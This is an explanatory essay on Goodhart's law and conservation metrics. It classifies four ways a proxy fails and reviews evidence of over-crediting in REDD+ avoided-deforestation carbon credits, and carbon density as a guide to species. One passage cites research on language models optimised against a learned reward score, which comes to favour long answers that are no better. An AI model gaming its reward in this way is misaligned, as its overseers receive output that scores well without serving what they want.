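# Why carbon and biodiversity metrics fail as targets, and what AI ecosystem managers would inherit

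## Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

A conservation metric is a measurable quantity that a government, fund or park agency uses to guide its decisions because it cannot easily measure what it wants. Governments want fewer extinctions, so they count the hectares inside their parks. Companies want less carbon dioxide in the air, so they buy carbon credits, which are tradable claims that a project kept one tonne of the gas out of the air or removed one tonne from it. Ecologists want to know how wild species in general are doing, so they compute an index from the species they have records for. In each case, the goal is what the manager wants, and the proxy is the number used in its place. The two usually moved together when someone chose the proxy, but they often stop doing so once money, law or a career depends on the number.

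Managers cannot simply drop proxies. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) argues that proxies are needed because anyone choosing among many options has to rank them on one scale, built with limited time and money before the long-run results are known. For example, a fund deciding this year which forests to pay for cannot wait until 2060 to see which ones are still standing.

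Suppose such a fund wants to prevent forest loss and can afford rangers for one of two forests, each of 10,000 hectares. One is beside a new road and would lose 3,000 hectares to farms over ten years without rangers, or 1,000 with them. The other is several days' walk from any market and would lose 100 hectares without rangers, or none with them. The fund's proxy is the area still under trees after ten years, because satellites measure that cheaply. With rangers, the remote forest would score higher, at 10,000 hectares to 9,000. Yet rangers would save 2,000 hectares beside the road and only 100 in the remote forest.

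Each forest's baseline, or counterfactual, is an estimate of what would have happened without the project, in this case the loss it would suffer without rangers. Conservation impact is the difference from that baseline. *Making parks make a difference* (Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro, 2015) defines impact this way for protected areas, comparing protection with no protection, and keeps the word "outcome" for the condition of the protected area itself. *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, 2021) counts both the loss that protection avoids and the recovery that it promotes. If the rangers also let 300 hectares of pasture beside the road grow back that would otherwise have stayed pasture, the impact there is 2,300 hectares. A benefit is "additional" if it would not have occurred without the project, so the 7,000 hectares that would have survived anyway are not additional.

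Nobody can observe a baseline. The fund can photograph the roadside forest after ten years with rangers, but it can only estimate what the forest would have looked like without them, usually from similar places that had no rangers. Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026) similarly notes that a forest may be intact because of protection or because it is far from roads, markets and settlements, and that monitoring the trees does not separate the two. Estimated impact is therefore also a proxy. It is a much better one than area standing, but switching to it replaces one kind of error with another, an error in the baseline that satellites cannot check.

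### From Goodhart's remark to four mechanisms

The general warning about such numbers is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks chose monetary measures that had a stable relation to inflation and made them targets. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relation then broke down. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", Goodhart wrote in 1975, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The version that most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the scoring of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a legal study of recommender systems, gives both versions. Campbell's law, from the American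 psychologist Donald Campbell, is more directly about people. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the harder people will press to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will distort the process it should monitor.

These observations don't explain why the relation collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. In its model, the world can be in many states, each with a goal value G and a proxy value M. The regulator, the paper's term for whoever sets the rule, can see M but not G, and accepts only states whose M is above a chosen threshold. In the fund's case, a state is a forest, M is the forest's score, and a higher threshold makes the fund more selective.

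Raising the threshold is the simplest form of optimisation pressure, which is how hard a person, a market or a program searches for states that score high on the proxy. A fund choosing between two forests applies very little pressure compared with thousands of developers searching several countries for the land that will earn the most credits. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how much these failures matter depends on the amount of pressure, and they single out artificial intelligence because it can apply much more.

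### Regressional failure

Whoever chooses the highest scores also chooses the largest measurement errors, so the goal falls short of the score. The model is one line:

M = G + noise

Most forests at the top of the list are there partly because they are good and partly because an error happened to raise their scores.

The size of the effect can be calculated if goal and noise are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top 1% of a normal curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so a fund that accepts the top 1% of forests by score gets a mean score of 2.67 × 1.41, or about 3.8. Goal and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of that score is noise, and the mean goal among the chosen forests is about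 1.9.

The mean goal of the chosen forests is therefore half their mean score. This is still far better than choosing at random, which would give a mean goal of 0. A fund that could see G directly and pick the best 1% would reach 2.7. If the fund accepts only the top 0.1% by score, the mean score rises to about 4.8 and the mean goal to about 2.4, so stricter selection increases both the goal and the gap between score and goal. Better measurement narrows the gap, and if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the mean goal is four-fifths of the mean score.

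Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four and say that it is unavoidable, because every inexact metric diverges from its goal at the top of the scale. They are right about the gap between M and G, but a Bayes estimate removes the disappointment, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. The fund moves each score toward the typical value by the amount that the noise warrants. In the example, it halves every score, so it expects 1.9 and gets 1.9.

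Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, though, so the fund still chooses the same forests. The correction improves the choice only when the noise has some structure to exploit. Demski and Garrabrant give an extreme case, in which the goal has standard deviation 1 and the error is always either +10 or −10. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value near 1, so subtracting 10 removes nearly all the error. In conservation, the more likely structure is that surveyors have measured some forests less accurately than others, and the fund should discount the less accurate scores more. This discounting assumes normal errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the tails are thick enough, choosing the very top scores can harm the goal.

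### Extremal failure

Pursuing high scores can also lead to conditions where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In model insufficiency, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the manager has fitted too simple a version of it. Suppose a fund wants carbon stored in wood and chooses among existing plantations by their density, since counting trees is cheaper than weighing them. It has studied plantations of 200 to 500 trees per hectare, where each tree holds roughly a tenth of a tonne of carbon, so it scores every plantation at 100 tonnes per thousand trees. But crowded trees grow thin, and the true figure is 100s − 20s² tonnes per hectare, where s is the number of trees in thousands. (All figures here are invented.) At 500 trees the score is 50 tonnes and the true figure is 45. At 2,500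 trees the score is 250 and the true figure is 125. At 4,000 trees the score is 400 and the true figure is 80, the same as for a plantation with a quarter as many trees.

Manheim and Garrabrant write this as a proxy equal to the goal plus an extra term that is small in every case observed so far. In the plantations, that term is 20s². Selecting by score favors cases where the term is large.

A change of regime is worse, because the relation itself changes at some boundary. Their model is G = M + x up to a point a, and G = M + y beyond it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the link between recorded wind speed and damage fails. In the plantations, the boundary might be the density above which a ground fire climbs and spreads from crown to crown. The fund could know the relation perfectly below that density and have no information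 about what happens above it. Careful study of its existing plantations might reveal the curve in the previous example, but it would not reveal this fire risk.

These cases differ from the regressional one with normal errors, where the goal kept rising as the fund became more selective, but more slowly than the score. In the plantations, going from 2,500 trees to 4,000 raises the score by 150 tonnes but lowers the carbon by 45. Demski and Garrabrant add that such a failure may give little or no warning, since the proxy can look sound under weak pressure.

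### Causal failure

So far the fund has only chosen among existing forests and plantations. Causal failure requires an intervention, in which the manager's action changes the proxy without affecting the goal because the two are not linked in the way the manager assumed. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal failure, which differ in where the manager intervenes in the causal chain.

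The manager may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Suppose ranger patrols reduce both illegal logging and snares, so that forests with few snares usually have little logging. A manager who cares about logging, but finds snares easier to count than stumps, sends as many patrols as possible to every forest. Logging may well fall. But all the forests now have the same patrols, and the remaining differences in snare counts come from chance local factors, so the manager can no longer use the counts to find where logging is worst. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the outcome need not be worse than before, but that further steering by the same number can be useless or counterproductive.

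The manager may instead act on an intermediary, a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. When a forest has more deer, more of them pass the cameras, and the survey collects more photographs. A salt lick in front of each camera also increases the number of deer that pass and the number of photographs, but not the number of deer in the forest. *Green Plants in the Red*, a global assessment of extinction risk among plants, raises a related worry that if an index is built on a sample of species, conservationists might help only the species in the sample.

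The crudest form is metric manipulation, in which the regulator changes the metric directly and nothing else. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades. A forest agency can do the same by lowering the minimum canopy cover for land to count as forest on its maps, which increases the country's recorded forest area without adding any trees.

A proxy can fail even when the person using it starts with accurate information. Manheim and Garrabrant note that if someone uses an accurate map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, building enough of them will slow the wind and make the map wrong.

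### Adversarial failure

In the remaining mechanism, other people or programs exploit the proxy for their own aims. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most readers think this is what Goodhart meant. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the mechanism into types by where the motive comes from.

In adversarial misalignment the other party already has a goal and sees which metric the regulator uses. Suppose an agency buys land for reserves, and scores each plot by its real value for wildlife plus some error X, perhaps because the satellite mistakes scrub for forest. A landowner wants to sell poor farmland. Knowing the agency's formula, the landowner offers plots that are both poor farmland and flattered by the satellite. In symbols, with R for the regulator and A for the landowner:

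M_R = G_R + X  
M_A = G_A × X

The landowner selects on M_A, the product of the landowner's goal and the agency's error, X. If X averages zero and is independent of farmland quality, M_A is uncorrelated with poor farmland over all plots. The agency then picks plots with high scores, which tend to have a high X, and among those plots M_A correlates positively with poor farmland. The agency thus unknowingly completes the landowner's selection. Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype Campbell's law.

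"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" uses the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator creates the motive by paying for the metric. The name comes from a story, which the paper treats as doubtful, about British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them. The payment adds the regulator's metric to the other party's goal, so G_A becomes G_A + M_R. In a normal cobra effect, the other party then changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed constant. Breeding cobras is one example. Another is a landowner who is paid for each seedling and fells old trees to make room for more.

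In a non-causal cobra effect, a person responds to a new motive by selecting among existing cases without changing them. An owner of fifty plots, offered money per tonne of estimated carbon, enrols the ten whose carbon is most overestimated. Unlike the owner with poor farmland to sell, this owner had no motive to select plots this way until the scheme began.

Thomas and Uminsky recount a well-documented case of such gaming from outside conservation. In the 2000s the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and some hospitals responded by keeping patients in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, whom the target did not reward, only 69% said they had been.

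### Four questions for sorting a case

The right remedy depends on the mechanism. Better instruments shrink a regressional gap but won't stop an agency from redrawing its definition of forest. Penalties may deter that agency but won't correct a curve that has been extrapolated too far. Few field studies of conservation metrics use these four terms, so readers have to infer the mechanism from what people did and what happened to the score and the goal. Four questions help identify it.

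- Would the gap remain if nobody acted and somebody only selected among existing states? If so, the failure is regressional or extremal. The evidence is a comparison of high and low scorers before any project began.
- Does the gap appear only outside the range in which anyone had checked the relation? That points to extremal failure, above all if the goal stalls or falls while the score climbs.
- Does the action move the proxy by a path that misses the goal? That is causal failure, and showing it takes measurements of both proxy and goal after the action, against a baseline.
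- Does someone gain from the gap? If so, the failure may be adversarial.

The question about gain is the weakest of the four, because in any market for credits somebody gains from almost every error. A developer can profit from a generous baseline that a regulator set in good faith. To call a case adversarial, one would also want evidence that the people who gained chose the sites, supplied the data or changed something on the ground, and that the errors favour them more than chance would explain.

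The fund with two forests picked the remote one because more trees would be standing there. Nobody did anything to raise that score. The fund only selected, and it overlooked that remoteness was keeping the trees standing. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this failure causal, even though the fund had the causes wrong. When a regulator makes that mistake but only selects, they class the result as regressional if the ignored cause behaves like ordinary noise, and as extremal if it does not. The extremal label fits better here because remoteness does not look like ordinary noise. It raises the score and removes the need for rangers at the same time, so a pickier fund would end up with remote forests almost exclusively.

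If the fund pays owners for forest still standing, the owners of remote forests apply first, because keeping their forest costs them nothing. They are exploiting the same gap as before. If a government instead declares the same remote forest a park in order to report more protected hectares, the failure is causal, because the declaration raises the proxy but barely affects forest loss.

Other writers define causal failure slightly differently. Thomas and Uminsky describe it as a non-causal relation between proxy and goal, so that intervening on one may not affect the other. This puts less weight on the difference between acting and selecting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimised too hard against a learned score, treats causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so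 a scoring model may come to reward length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper predicted that the two kinds of failure would look alike in its data. They would also look alike in a table of forest scores and forest losses, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the high scores came about.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. In the adversarial form, the adversary always works through one of the other three mechanisms. The landowner with unrepresentative plots makes a regressional error worse, the one who fells old trees to plant seedlings intervenes causally, and a third might push a plantation past the densities at which the formula was tested. "Adversarial" therefore describes who caused the failure, and a case of gaming needs a second label for how it happened.

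## Carbon credits for avoided deforestation

Anyone who sells a carbon credit for forest that is still standing has to claim that some of it would otherwise be gone. Most of these credits come from projects that earn money by preventing deforestation, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, plus related work such as sustainable forest management). *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) reports that buyers traded 227.7 million credits from forestry and other land uses in 2021, two-thirds of them from REDD+ projects. The main standard-setter is Verra, which runs the largest voluntary certification scheme, the Verified Carbon Standard.

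### How a project earns credits

Verra requires a project area to be fully forested when the project starts, so the land has little recent clearing on which to base a forecast. The developer therefore chooses a larger reference region where people clear forest for similar reasons, and uses satellite images to measure how much forest it lost over roughly the past ten years. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) compares the four methods that most existing projects used. Two generally require the region's slope, forest type and similar features to be within 10% of the project's values, one allows 20%, and one sets no range.

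Next the developer projects the region's forest loss forward, as an average or a trend, and assigns part of it to the project. Two of the methods apply the region's percentage rate of loss to the project area. The other two use a risk map, built from features such as distance to roads. They assign the predicted clearing to the riskiest land first and count only the clearing that falls inside the project boundary. The result is the project's baseline, which usually stayed fixed for ten years. An outside auditor checks it before Verra registers the project.

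Later the developer measures how much forest the project area actually lost, and an auditor verifies that figure too. The developer subtracts the observed loss from the baseline and converts the difference into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some tonnes are deducted for leakage, which is clearing that the project has pushed elsewhere, and some go into a reserve in case the forest burns or is otherwise lost later. Verra issues one credit for each remaining tonne.

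A hypothetical project covers 100,000 hectares of forest, and its baseline assumes that 1% of the area, or 1,000 hectares, would be lost each year without the project. Satellites show that 300 hectares were lost in a year, so the developer claims to have saved 700. At 300 tonnes per hectare, that makes 210,000 credits before deductions. If the forest would have lost only 400 hectares without the project, rangers saved 100 hectares and only 30,000 of the credits are genuine. Adding 100 hectares to the baseline earns the developer as many credits as saving 100 hectares of forest.

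A developer calculates the reduction by subtracting observed forest loss from a forecast made years earlier. Verra stresses in its technical review of the controversy that it issues credits only for reductions that have already happened, but that is true only of the observed loss.

### Comparing projects with land that had none

Independent evaluators replace the forecast with the forest loss on similar land without a project. Thales West and colleagues did this in 2020 for 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of two to nine rural properties whose forest loss had followed the project's before it began. The control's later loss served as the baseline. By Verra's count, only four of the 12 projects did better than their controls. The developers had based their forecasts on the high deforestation rates before 2004, but Brazil's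 government cut forest loss sharply between 2004 and 2012.

The 2023 study covered Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia, where there had been no comparable national fall in deforestation. For each project, West and colleagues scattered circles of the same size across the country and kept those that had been under similar deforestation pressure before the project began. They then weighted these circles to match the project site's past deforestation and used them as controls. In the preprint, 6 of 26 project sites lost significantly less forest than their controls. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, the version published in *Science*, reports 8 of 26.

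Even where projects helped, the effect was much smaller than claimed. On one set of controls, the Peruvian projects avoided an average of 686 hectares of loss a year, against an average baseline of 3,661. The Colombian projects avoided an average of 49 hectares, against a baseline of 2,550. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the preprint estimates that 5.5 million of the 89 million credits that developers expected by 2020, or about 6%, reflected additional reductions. Companies and others had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

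In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) found that projects did reduce deforestation, though by a small absolute amount. They compared 30-metre squares of forest inside 40 projects in nine countries with similar squares outside. Over the first five years, deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%), or about 0.2% a year instead of 0.4%. Halving the loss is useful, but a project with a baseline of 1.2% a year could sell credits for a full percentage point of avoided loss, five times what it achieved.

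*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) covers carbon crediting in general, not only forest projects. Using that assessment and the 2023 West study, Rau (2025) estimates that 7% to 25% of REDD+ credits represent genuine reductions. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations covering 44 projects. Of these, 36 lost less forest than their controls, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Altogether, the developers claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects claimed less than they had achieved.

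The six evaluations are not fully independent. West led two, Guizar-Coutiño led two, and Swinfield and colleagues produced one themselves. Three of the six used the same satellite product.

### The case against the evaluations

The most detailed attack on the 2023 study came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They start with the satellite data, a global map of forest loss whose makers warn against using it to measure areas directly. Suppose the map catches a share R_d of the land that people really cleared, and wrongly flags a share R_f of the forest still standing. In an area A with true clearing D, the map then shows

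flagged area = R_d × D + R_f × (A − D)

If two areas of equal size have the same error rates, subtracting one from the other leaves

flagged difference = (R_d − R_f) × (D₁ − D₂)

The map therefore makes every estimate of avoided loss too low. In wet tropical forest, where R_d is 0.83 and R_f is 0.002, it shows 83% of the true difference. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found an R_d of 0.19 and an R_f of 0.08 in dry African woodland. With those values, a project that stopped all clearing would seem to have stopped only 11% of it.

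Their second complaint is that the controls differ from the project areas. One Congolese project lies in dense rainforest, but three of its four control circles are in savanna woodland and the fourth is more than 600 kilometres away. The project was meant to keep a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the controls was in a concession. Some projects in Peru and Colombia had controls on the other side of the Andes.

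West and colleagues tested their controls on years before each project began. A control passed if its cumulative forest loss differed from the project's actual loss by no more than 0.5% of the project's area. Mitchard and colleagues reply that ten projects had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in total, so their controls could be wrong by 100% and still pass. They applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. They chose one of the cut-offs partly because it kept the sites where the match looked good by eye. Removing one filter for choosing controls also reversed the outcome for seven sites. A Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

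Finally, they found two calculation errors. The study had compared avoided loss with the 89 million credits that developers predicted, although Verra had issued only 65 million. It had also used too low a figure for carbon per hectare. Correcting both errors raises the genuine share from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues concede is "still far from 100%". Five of them work for Space Intelligence, a company that sells monitoring data for such projects, and another is an unpaid adviser to Verra. These interests don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

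Verra's own reply argues that people clear forest because of local farming practices and access to markets and technology, which controls built from slope, tree cover and distance to towns miss. It also says that West and colleagues matched controls to the clearing in a 10-kilometre belt around each project, which is likely to be low, while developers choose land because it is under threat, so the controls would understate the threat of clearing. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) adds that each synthetic control consisted of between one and nine circles, and asks why a distant circle should be a better guide than a region the developer selected with local knowledge. It also says that evaluators make discretionary choices and could pick the convenient ones.

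The technical review also discusses the consistency of the 2020 and 2022 evaluations, which had 12 Brazilian projects in common. The 2020 evaluation found less forest loss in four of them, and the 2022 evaluation found less deforestation in 11. Verra called the 2022 study moderately reliable and the West studies "patently unreliable".

### What survives the objections

The critics are largely right about single projects, because a buyer cannot learn whether a project worked from an evaluation whose result changes sign when a filter is removed. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, accept that results can depend on the method and that no single after-the-fact method is conclusive.

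For projects as a group, the critics' case has become much weaker. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the 2022 study that Verra had found moderately reliable. The re-analysis could compare 23 projects with their certified claims. Those projects claimed to have avoided about 123,000 hectares of deforestation, while the estimate was 32,000, a ratio of 3.9. The claims came from monitoring reports written afterwards, so the objection about comparing results with early predictions doesn't apply. Two projects accounted for about half of the claimed area, and five had claimed too little.

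The same paper addresses the argument about local drivers. A hidden factor could make a good project look useless if it both attracted projects and increased clearing. The strongest factor the team could measure was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town. The estimate already matched or exceeded the claim in five of the 23 projects. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would raise that number to ten, and one twice as strong, to 15. The team knows of no candidate that strong, and neither Verra nor Mitchard and colleagues estimate the size of the factors they name. This is good evidence against hidden drivers as a general explanation, but weaker evidence about any one project, since a factor twice as strong as accessibility is unlikely but not impossible.

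Swinfield and colleagues tested whether global satellite maps detect less clearing than the projects' own maps. In 36 project areas, a European map of humid tropical forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps. The difference disappeared under a stricter definition of deforestation. The researchers could not repeat the test for reference regions, because project documents rarely report the loss there. The test also doesn't address Mitchard and colleagues' argument about dry woodland, since the European map covers humid forest and the 2023 study used a different map. It is still unclear whether the projects in Tanzania and Zambia achieved anything. In humid forest, where most of the evidence lies, developers claimed between four and eleven times too much overall.

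### Lucky baselines and chosen baselines

Baselines can be inflated without dishonesty. Suppose that many forests would each lose exactly 1% a year without a project. Developers estimate this rate without bias, but their errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If every forest earned credits, the high and low estimates would cancel out. But if only forests with an estimate above 1% earn credits, their mean estimate is about 1.4%, because the upper half of a normal curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Even if these projects stop all clearing, they save 1 hectare in every 100 each year but sell credits for 1.4, so roughly 29% of the credits represent no avoided deforestation.

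The surplus stays at 0.4 points even if the rangers do a poor job. A project that only reduces the loss to 0.6% saves 0.4 points but sells credits for 0.8, so half of its credits are false.

If a buyer ranks honest projects by claimed savings and takes the top half, the failure is regressional, and a buyer who knows the size of the errors can discount the claims. But the same 1.4% results if developers enrol only forests where the estimated loss exceeds the loss they privately expect. This failure is adversarial, though it depends on the same estimation errors.

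Developers can raise the baseline further through their choice of reference region or method. A developer who draws up four independent baselines for the same forest and submits the highest will submit a baseline of about 1.5% on average, or almost 1.8% with ten attempts. The registry can no longer work out the right discount, because only the developer knows how many attempts were made. This is also adversarial, but it works through metric manipulation, a causal failure.

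Verra's older methods left plenty of room for such attempts. West, Bomfim and Haya applied all four methods to the same four projects, and on average the highest baseline was more than 14 times the lowest. The risk maps added more choices, because different algorithms can produce equally defensible maps that predict clearing in different places. West and colleagues (2025) cite a check of nine projects in which the models scored at most 11.7% for reproducing past deforestation, where 100% is a perfect match.

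It is harder to show that developers used this freedom on purpose. Swinfield and colleagues compared 17 projects with their reference regions and found the regions easier to reach and less forested. One Peruvian project was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest health facility, but its reference region, just outside the boundary, was 13.8 hours away. Across the 17 projects, median forest loss during the project years was 0.69% a year in the reference regions and 0.41% in the evaluators' controls, though with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant. Random errors would produce reference regions with too little deforestation about as often as regions with too much. *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*, by the ratings agency Calyx Global, shows reference areas that the agency describes as gerrymandered.

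But the tendency toward busy reference regions also has innocent explanations. Verra required project areas to be fully forested but allowed most reference regions to contain farmland, so the reference regions would tend to be more accessible even if every developer were honest. Buyers who favour large claims will also end up with the projects whose reference regions happened to be busiest.

A better test is to compare the baseline a developer submitted with the others it could have submitted. If developers chose a method without regard to how many credits it would yield, the submitted baseline would fall anywhere among the alternatives. Swinfield and colleagues made this comparison where they could. For most projects, the method used to issue credits substantially overstated avoided loss, while another approved method, or the same one with different settings, would have given a more credible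 figure. They conclude that this flexibility contributed to over-crediting, and note that developers and certification bodies both have a financial interest in more credits. A developer might still have picked a method for convenience. Drafts of rejected baselines and estimates for forests that developers considered but never enrolled would show whether this happened, but the published evaluations include neither.

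The size of the gap does not settle the question either. In the 17 projects, the median certified claim was 0.95% of the forest a year, and the independent estimate was 0.18%. For honest errors to produce that 0.77-point surplus under the rule in the example, their standard deviation would have to be nearly one point, more than twice the rate at which the control forests were disappearing. The 14-fold spread between approved methods makes errors that large less implausible.

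Swinfield and colleagues also estimated which steps in the procedure produced the surplus. Replacing the evaluators' controls with the developers' reference regions accounted for about 57% of it, and forecasting for about 78%. The shares add up to more than 100% because differences between satellite maps reduced the surplus. These figures are rough because they come from only 17 projects, and they don't explain why the steps went wrong. West and colleagues (2023) had proposed poor foresight, failure to update for changing conditions, and gaming as explanations for the inflated baselines, without determining how much each contributed. Later evidence makes it likely that gaming played a part, but doesn't establish how large a part.

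Some errors fit neither pattern. The old Brazilian baselines were too high because national policy changed, which raised every project's claim at once, without anyone selecting projects whose baselines happened to be high. This error would become adversarial only if developers enrolled because they knew the old deforestation rates were out of date.

Leakage is a causal failure because a project that sends loggers to the next valley lowers the loss inside its boundary, which the auditor measures, but leaves the carbon in the air unchanged. West and colleagues (2025) report that 75 projects deducted an average of 2.6% for people moving their clearing elsewhere and 4.4% for market effects. A separate review of the forest sector found average leakage of 39.6%, with estimates from −10% to 100%. The 2022 evaluation found no sign of serious leakage within 10 kilometres of its projects, but a search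 that close would miss buyers getting their timber or beef from another province instead.

### One baseline for a whole jurisdiction

Verra released a new method, VM0048, in November 2023, and developers with projects under the older methods must switch to it. The baseline now starts from a jurisdiction, which is a country or a state. Verra's data providers average the jurisdiction's annual forest loss over a recent period of five or six years and use the result as the forecast. They then map the risk of clearing across all of the jurisdiction's forest and divide the forecast loss according to risk. The developer gets the figure for the project's land from Verra and multiplies it by the carbon per hectare.

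Developers can no longer choose the reference region, the forecasting model or the forest map. Total predicted loss is also capped, because a hectare assigned to one project cannot be assigned to another. Verra has also shortened the life of a baseline from ten years to six, according to Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy*.

Developers still decide whether to enrol, and Verra publishes a free provisional version of each risk map so they can judge whether a project is worth registering. Suppose a state correctly forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares, spread over ten tracts that would each lose 100. The map assigns 140 hectares to five of the tracts and 60 to the other five, so the total is still correct. If only the owners of the first five enrol, and they stop all clearing, they sell credits for 700 hectares after saving 500. Without any manipulation, 29% of the credits are false, the same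 share as before.

In practice the forecast total will be wrong too. Swinfield and colleagues note that actual loss in jurisdictions without projects has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. They point out that this would cause no systematic bias if jurisdictions enrolled at random. But a government may enrol when it expects clearing to fall anyway, and the prospect of enrolment may encourage extra clearing beforehand, which raises the baseline. Allocating the total within the jurisdiction still depends on modelling future clearing, and such modelling was the largest source of over-crediting in the 17 projects they studied. Developers also still supply their own figures for carbon per hectare. The new rules do not cover planned deforestation, such as converting forest to plantation under an existing permit.

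The first results concern baselines. Fontes, Silva and Platts, of the ratings agency BeZero, examined Verra's provisional maps for the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Mato Grosso, Pará and Rondônia. They expect many projects there to receive far fewer credits, with baselines closer to BeZero's own estimates from comparison land. Some projects may no longer cover their costs unless credit prices rise. They also warn that a map for a whole state misses local complications such as land disputes. Baselines fell once developers lost control of them, which fits the account that developers' freedom under the old rules caused much of the damage. However, a more accurate method would lower baselines even if every developer had been honest. Verra has since published maps for Acre and for Peru.

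Credits have come more slowly. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* described the first ones as still to come, so evaluators have had little chance to compare the new credits with forests that had no project. When they can, the public maps will show them the baseline offered to every forest in a jurisdiction, including those whose owners did not enrol, which the older methods never did. If the map turns out to have overstated deforestation risk mainly on enrolled land, the cause will be the owners' choices about whether to enrol.

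## Carbon density as a guide to where species are

Even genuine carbon credits measure only carbon, though the fund buying them may also want to protect species. Carbon density, the tonnes of carbon held in the plants on each hectare, is an appealing proxy for where species are, partly because carbon already attracts funding. Governments and companies pledged almost US$10 billion to REDD+ between 2004 and 2015, at least ten times earlier levels of conservation finance, according to *Carbon-focused conservation may fail to protect the most biodiverse tropical forests* (Ferreira, Lennox and colleagues, 2018). Carbon is also easier to map, since satellites can estimate it for a whole country, while counting a forest's beetles takes fieldwork. If the forests with the most carbon also had the most species, climate money would protect both without species counts.

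Clearing a forest removes its carbon and most forest species, so carbon density must indicate to some degree where species are. How well it does so depends on which places one compares.

### Agreement across the planet

Strassburg, Kelly and colleagues divided the world's land into 15,018 hexagons of about 12,500 square kilometres each and counted the mammal, bird and amphibian species whose mapped ranges touched each one (*Global congruence of carbon storage and biodiversity in terrestrial ecosystems*, 2010). The rank correlation between carbon density and number of species was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was still 0.73 when they compared only hexagons 1,400 kilometres apart, so that neighbours didn't count as separate evidence.

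Much of this agreement comes from the extremes, since deserts and polar regions have little carbon and few species, and tropical forests have a lot of both. The correlation was weaker for the species that matter most to a manager trying to prevent extinctions, at 0.55 for threatened species and 0.42 for those with the smallest ranges. One likely reason is that the Amazon and the Congo Basin, the two largest tropical forests, have relatively few threatened or small-ranged species. Even when all species were counted, hexagons with similar carbon could differ about fivefold in number of species. Strassburg and colleagues warn that species-rich places with little carbon, such as the Brazilian Cerrado and South Africa's Succulent Karoo, could lose conservation money to carbon-rich forests and also draw farmers who are kept out of those forests.

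Each hexagon covers 1.25 million hectares, more than twelve times the area of the hypothetical credit project in the previous section. A fund usually chooses among forests in one country, so its options don't include the deserts that strengthen the correlation. Coarse maps can also hide places where high carbon and many threatened species coincide. South America's Atlantic Forest has only 7% of its original cover left, so its hexagons show little carbon and many threatened species, although the remaining fragments are rich in both.

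### What happens above 100 tonnes

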